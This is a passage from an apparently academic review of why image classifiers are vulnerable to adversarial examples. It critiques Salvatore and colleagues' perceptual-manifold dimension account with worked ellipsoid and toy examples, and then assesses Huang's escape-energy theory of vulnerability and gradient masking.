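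Samples from the ordinary network's perceptual manifolds look like noise. In the most robust networks, some samples from the lowest-dimensional classes look like the class the network assigns them. For one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the samples included recognisable horses, dogs and deer, from manifolds with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively. But even in the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples vary match those of photographs only slightly better than chance. Reducing the number of dimensions would therefore not be enough to make a network's perceptual manifolds resemble natural images.

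### The ellipsoid model

A set's dimension does not determine its distance from other points, so Salvatore and colleagues worked out the distance for a simple shape. They took a solid ellipsoid with $k$ dimensions, centred at a random point in the $d$-dimensional cube of images, and estimated its expected squared distance from a random image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}^2\big] \approx \frac{d-k}{6} + \max\left\{0, \; \sqrt{\frac{k}{6}} - R\right\}^2 .$$

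Here $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Each value of the random image and of the random centre has variance 1/12, so their difference has variance 1/6. In the $d-k$ directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the whole difference contributes to the distance, which gives the first term. In the other $k$ directions, the image is about $\sqrt{k/6}$ from the centre, and only the part of that length beyond $R$ contributes.

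Salvatore and colleagues drew the semi-axes evenly from the range 6 to 30, so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid had roughly the volume they estimated for the ordinary network's perceptual manifold. This gives $R \approx 19.3$. For comparison, the last column of the table uses semi-axes of length 1.

| Dimension $k$ | Squared distance, semi-axes 6 to 30 | Squared distance, semi-axes of 1 |
|---|---|---|
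| 20 | 509 | 509 |
| 1,536 | 256 | 481 |
| 3,072 | 11 | 468 |

Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 50 at full dimension, where the formula gives 11. Their figure is right for the ellipsoid, since an exact calculation of the nearest point gives about 52. The formula's result is too low because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of radius $R$. The long axes contribute most to $R$, but a random image falls outside the ellipsoid mainly because of the short axes.

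Even with the correct figure, the nearest point of the ellipsoid is about four times too far away for an attack to reach, because an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3.0. The model shows that distance can fall sharply as dimension rises, but not that it falls far enough to produce adversarial examples.

The last column shows how much the result depends on size. With semi-axes of 1, raising the dimension from 20 to 3,072 reduces the squared distance only from 509 to 468. A set can extend in every direction and still be far from almost everything, so the explanation works only if perceptual manifolds are large as well as high-dimensional.

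### Does high dimension cause vulnerability?

The evidence from real networks is a correlation, and the sampling method may produce part of it. Pure noise varies equally in every direction, so a million unoptimised noise images would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063. The ordinary network's ratio of 3,060 is almost the same because the search barely changed the noise it started from.

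*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a similar bias in measurements of language models, where noise equal in all directions pulls the participation ratio towards the full number of dimensions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues found in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) that the ratio is also highly biased when there are few samples. This bias is a smaller concern for the CIFAR-10 figures, which levelled off as the number of samples approached a million.

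Starting the search from noise also creates some of the link between dimension and distance. If a small step reaches the class, the distance is short and the participation ratio stays near its maximum. If the search has to go far, it replaces much of the noise with patterns the network responds to, which tends to lower the ratio.

The link between measured dimension and robust accuracy also doesn't establish that high dimension causes vulnerability. A network is vulnerable when small steps along its gradient change its answer, and in such a network a search from noise should also succeed quickly. Vulnerability could therefore cause the high measured dimension, or something else, such as scores that change too steeply, could cause both.

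The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 is another difficulty. Robust networks are often only 60% to 70% confident in their correct answers on CIFAR-10, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident, so the threshold selects unusually extreme images for a robust network. Halving all of a network's output scores would not change its decisions, but it would double the original lead in score that an image needs to be in the perceptual manifold. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer.

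Salvatore and colleagues also suggest that low dimension is necessary for robustness, but this cannot hold for all data. Suppose one class consists of plain grey images with brightness between 0.55 and 0.65, and the other of plain grey images with brightness between 0.35 and 0.45, so that each class has only one dimension. A classifier that compares average brightness with 0.5 resists every L-infinity perturbation of 8/255, because such a perturbation shifts the average by at most about 0.031.

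Now suppose this classifier is 90% confident in "light" once the average reaches 0.52. A noise image averages about 0.5, so the search stops after raising every value by about 0.02, a squared distance of about 1.2. The samples still vary in about 3,071 directions. By Salvatore and colleagues' measures the classifier is severely misaligned, yet it has no adversarial examples within the budget. Random noise lies between the two classes, so its distance from "light" is a poor guide to how far a dark image is from "light". If low dimension is necessary for photographs, the reason must involve something more specific about photographs or the networks that classify them.

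The results for real networks are also consistent with other causes. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had a participation ratio of 1,397 for dogs but 3,016 for frogs, and the frog value is close to that of a network with no robustness. The most robust networks still fail within a squared distance of 3 on about a fifth of the images they otherwise classify correctly, even though the search had to go far from noise to reach their perceptual manifolds. An adversarial example only has to cross the nearest decision boundary, not reach 90% confidence in a particular class, so the distance to a perceptual manifold can be much larger than the distance to an error.

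The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues consider every input a network would accept but only natural images for people. People also recognise cats in drawings and noisy photographs. Suppose that photographs of cats vary equally in ten directions, with a variance of 18 in each, and that someone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value. People would still see cats, and the images would now vary in all 3,072 directions, but their participation ratio would rise only from 10 to about 14. Including such images would therefore probably do little to narrow the gap in participation ratio, but it could narrow the gap in 2NN dimension, because that method tries to count every direction in which the images can vary.

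A direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, without training them against attacks, and then measure their robustness. None of the 18 networks was trained to lower this dimension. Comparing classes within one network would also help show whether attackers can more easily reach classes with higher-dimensional manifolds.

Random slices of image space could give a measure of dimension that depends less on where a search from noise stops. A random flat slice usually meets a flat set only if their dimensions add up to at least $d$, so the slice dimension needed to meet the set indicates the set's own dimension. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) studied the effective dimension of the same kind of high-confidence region and drew on Gordon's theorem about random subspaces that miss a set.

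### The case against rival explanations

Salvatore and colleagues' best argument is against explanations that rely on the dimension of the whole image space or, like Gilmer and colleagues', on the dimension of the data. Those dimensions were the same for all 18 CIFAR-10 networks, so they cannot explain why some networks are more robust than others. The dimension of a perceptual manifold, however, differs between networks, and training can change it.

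Salvatore and colleagues consider Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's account incomplete because it depends on directions off the data manifold, and Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. A large perceptual manifold could contain both kinds, but Salvatore and colleagues do not predict how common each kind should be.

They make two objections to the feature explanation of Ilyas and colleagues. The first is that accepting non-robust features as legitimate gives up on making machine vision work like human vision. This is a reason to want different networks, but it isn't evidence about why current ones fail. The second is that robust networks compress the whole perceptual manifold, which Salvatore and colleagues think would not happen if these networks merely ignored certain features. But the compression is compatible with the feature explanation. If a network no longer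 responds to many faint patterns, a search from noise has to build visible ones, which can make its samples less varied.

Salvatore and colleagues can more easily fit Schmidt and colleagues' result that robustness needs more data into their account. They suggest that synthetic training images help by bringing a network's perceptual manifolds closer to the real distribution of images. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by measuring the manifolds' dimension in networks that differ only in the number of training images.

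### Whether a failure exists and whether an attack reaches it

Salvatore and colleagues' distances depend both on how close a class region is and on how well the search finds its nearest point. Huang's measure-geometric theory treats these as separate questions. Suppose that a classifier gives the correct answer wherever some function $f$ is positive. The escape energy of an input $x$ is

$$\phi(x) = \inf_{\xi \in \mathcal{A}_x} \, p\big(x, \xi_{\mathrm{end}}\big),$$

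where $\mathcal{A}_x$ is the set of allowed paths from $x$ to the decision boundary, $\xi_{\mathrm{end}}$ is the point where a path $\xi$ first reaches the boundary, and $p$ measures the size of the change. The infimum is the smallest size that the allowed paths can reach or approach. For a budget $\epsilon$, the escape set contains every point of the data manifold $\mathcal{M}$ that can fail within that budget:

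$$X_\epsilon = \{x \in \mathcal{M} : \phi(x) \leq \epsilon\} .$$

The share of the data in $X_\epsilon$ is called the vulnerable mass.

Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the classifier is correct between -1 and 13. If every path is allowed and $p$ is ordinary distance, then $\phi(x)$ is the smaller of $x+1$ and $13-x$. With a budget of 2, the inputs from 0 to 1 can fail, so the vulnerable mass is 10%. With a budget of 4, the inputs from 0 to 3 and from 9 to 10 can fail, raising the vulnerable mass to 40%. Above a budget of 3, the vulnerable mass grows twice as fast because the attacker can reach both boundaries.

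An attack can miss these failures. Suppose the classifier's score for the correct answer peaks at 0.5 and falls steadily towards zero on both sides. An input at 1 is 2 away from the failure at -1, but a gradient attack moves it right because that lowers the score. With a budget of 2, the attack stops at 3 without causing an error. It moves only the inputs below 0.5 towards the failure, so it succeeds on 5% of the data although 10% is vulnerable. Measured robust accuracy is therefore 95%, while the true figure is 90%. Starting from a random point within the budget would help. For the input at 1, the attack would have a 37.5% chance of starting to the left of the peak and reaching the failure.

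In more dimensions, Huang measures how efficiently an attack's movement reduces the remaining escape energy. Leaving out the allowances for approximate directions, the theorem says that each unit of movement reduces the energy by at least

$$s \cos\theta ,$$

where $s$ is how steeply the energy falls in its best direction and $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and the attack's. If $s = 1$ and every step is 60 degrees off, each unit of movement removes at least half a unit of energy. Without detours, a successful attack then needs a perturbation at most twice as large as the smallest possible one. An attack that follows a misleading gradient may have no such guarantee, which is how Huang's theory describes gradient masking.

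Another theorem concerns how fast the vulnerable mass grows. If the data manifold has $k$ dimensions, raising the budget from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon+t$ adds an amount that grows, for small $t$, in proportion to

$$t^{(k-s_0)/\beta} .$$

Here $s_0$ is the number of directions in which the escape energy stays constant, and $\beta$ is the power of distance with which it rises in the others. If failures on a two-dimensional manifold spread from a single point and the energy rises linearly with distance, then $s_0 = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. Doubling a small $t$ makes the newly vulnerable area four times as large. If the energy instead rises with the square of distance, then $\beta = 2$ and the area only doubles. Two networks with the same robust accuracy at one budget could therefore differ greatly at a slightly larger budget.

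### Explanation or common language

Huang gives most of the older explanations a place in this theory:

| Older explanation | Part of the theory that it concerns |
|---|---|
| Codimension (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell) | The data manifold and the paths that leave it |
| Concentration of measure (Gilmer and colleagues) | The distribution of the data, and so the vulnerable mass |
| Linearity and boundary tilting | The escape energy near the decision boundary |
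| Perturbations that work on many inputs or models | Whether the same route to failure still works after the input or model changes |
| Non-robust features (Ilyas and colleagues) | The escape energy, the gradient that guides the attack, or both |

This account helps show when two explanations address different questions. For example, Nakkiran's attack and ordinary PGD can find different kinds of errors in the same network. Both results can hold if the network has many failures within the perturbation budget and each attack finds a different kind.

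The theory does not explain why the escape energy of photographs is so small. It takes the decision boundary as given, whereas boundary tilting, non-robust features and superposition are proposals about how it formed. The theory is compatible with all three, so it gives no reason to prefer one. It describes a transferable perturbation as one that also moves the input towards failure in a second model, but does not predict which models will share such perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic experiments went further by linking transfer to correlations in the data.

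Which failures count as reachable, rather than merely existing, also depends on which paths are allowed. Huang describes the allowed paths as those of the chosen attack or intervention, not all possible perturbations. In the one-dimensional example, allowing only paths that follow the gradient would raise the escape energy of the input at 1 from 2 to 12. The failure at -1 would disappear from the escape set, although it would be as close as before. To keep existence and reachability separate, researchers would have to define the allowed paths by the threat model and treat the attack's own path as one of them.

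Huang presents the theory as a common language for more specific explanations, which fairly describes what it offers so far. It rests on twelve assumptions and includes no experiments. It could become more than a common language if researchers tested its growth law. They would measure the dimensions and the exponent $\beta$ in a trained network, use them to predict how its vulnerable mass grows, and compare the prediction with attacks at closely spaced budgets. This test may work only for small networks, because Huang expects the local patterns behind the law to become unstable in large models, where a slight change of scale or context can expose different weaknesses.
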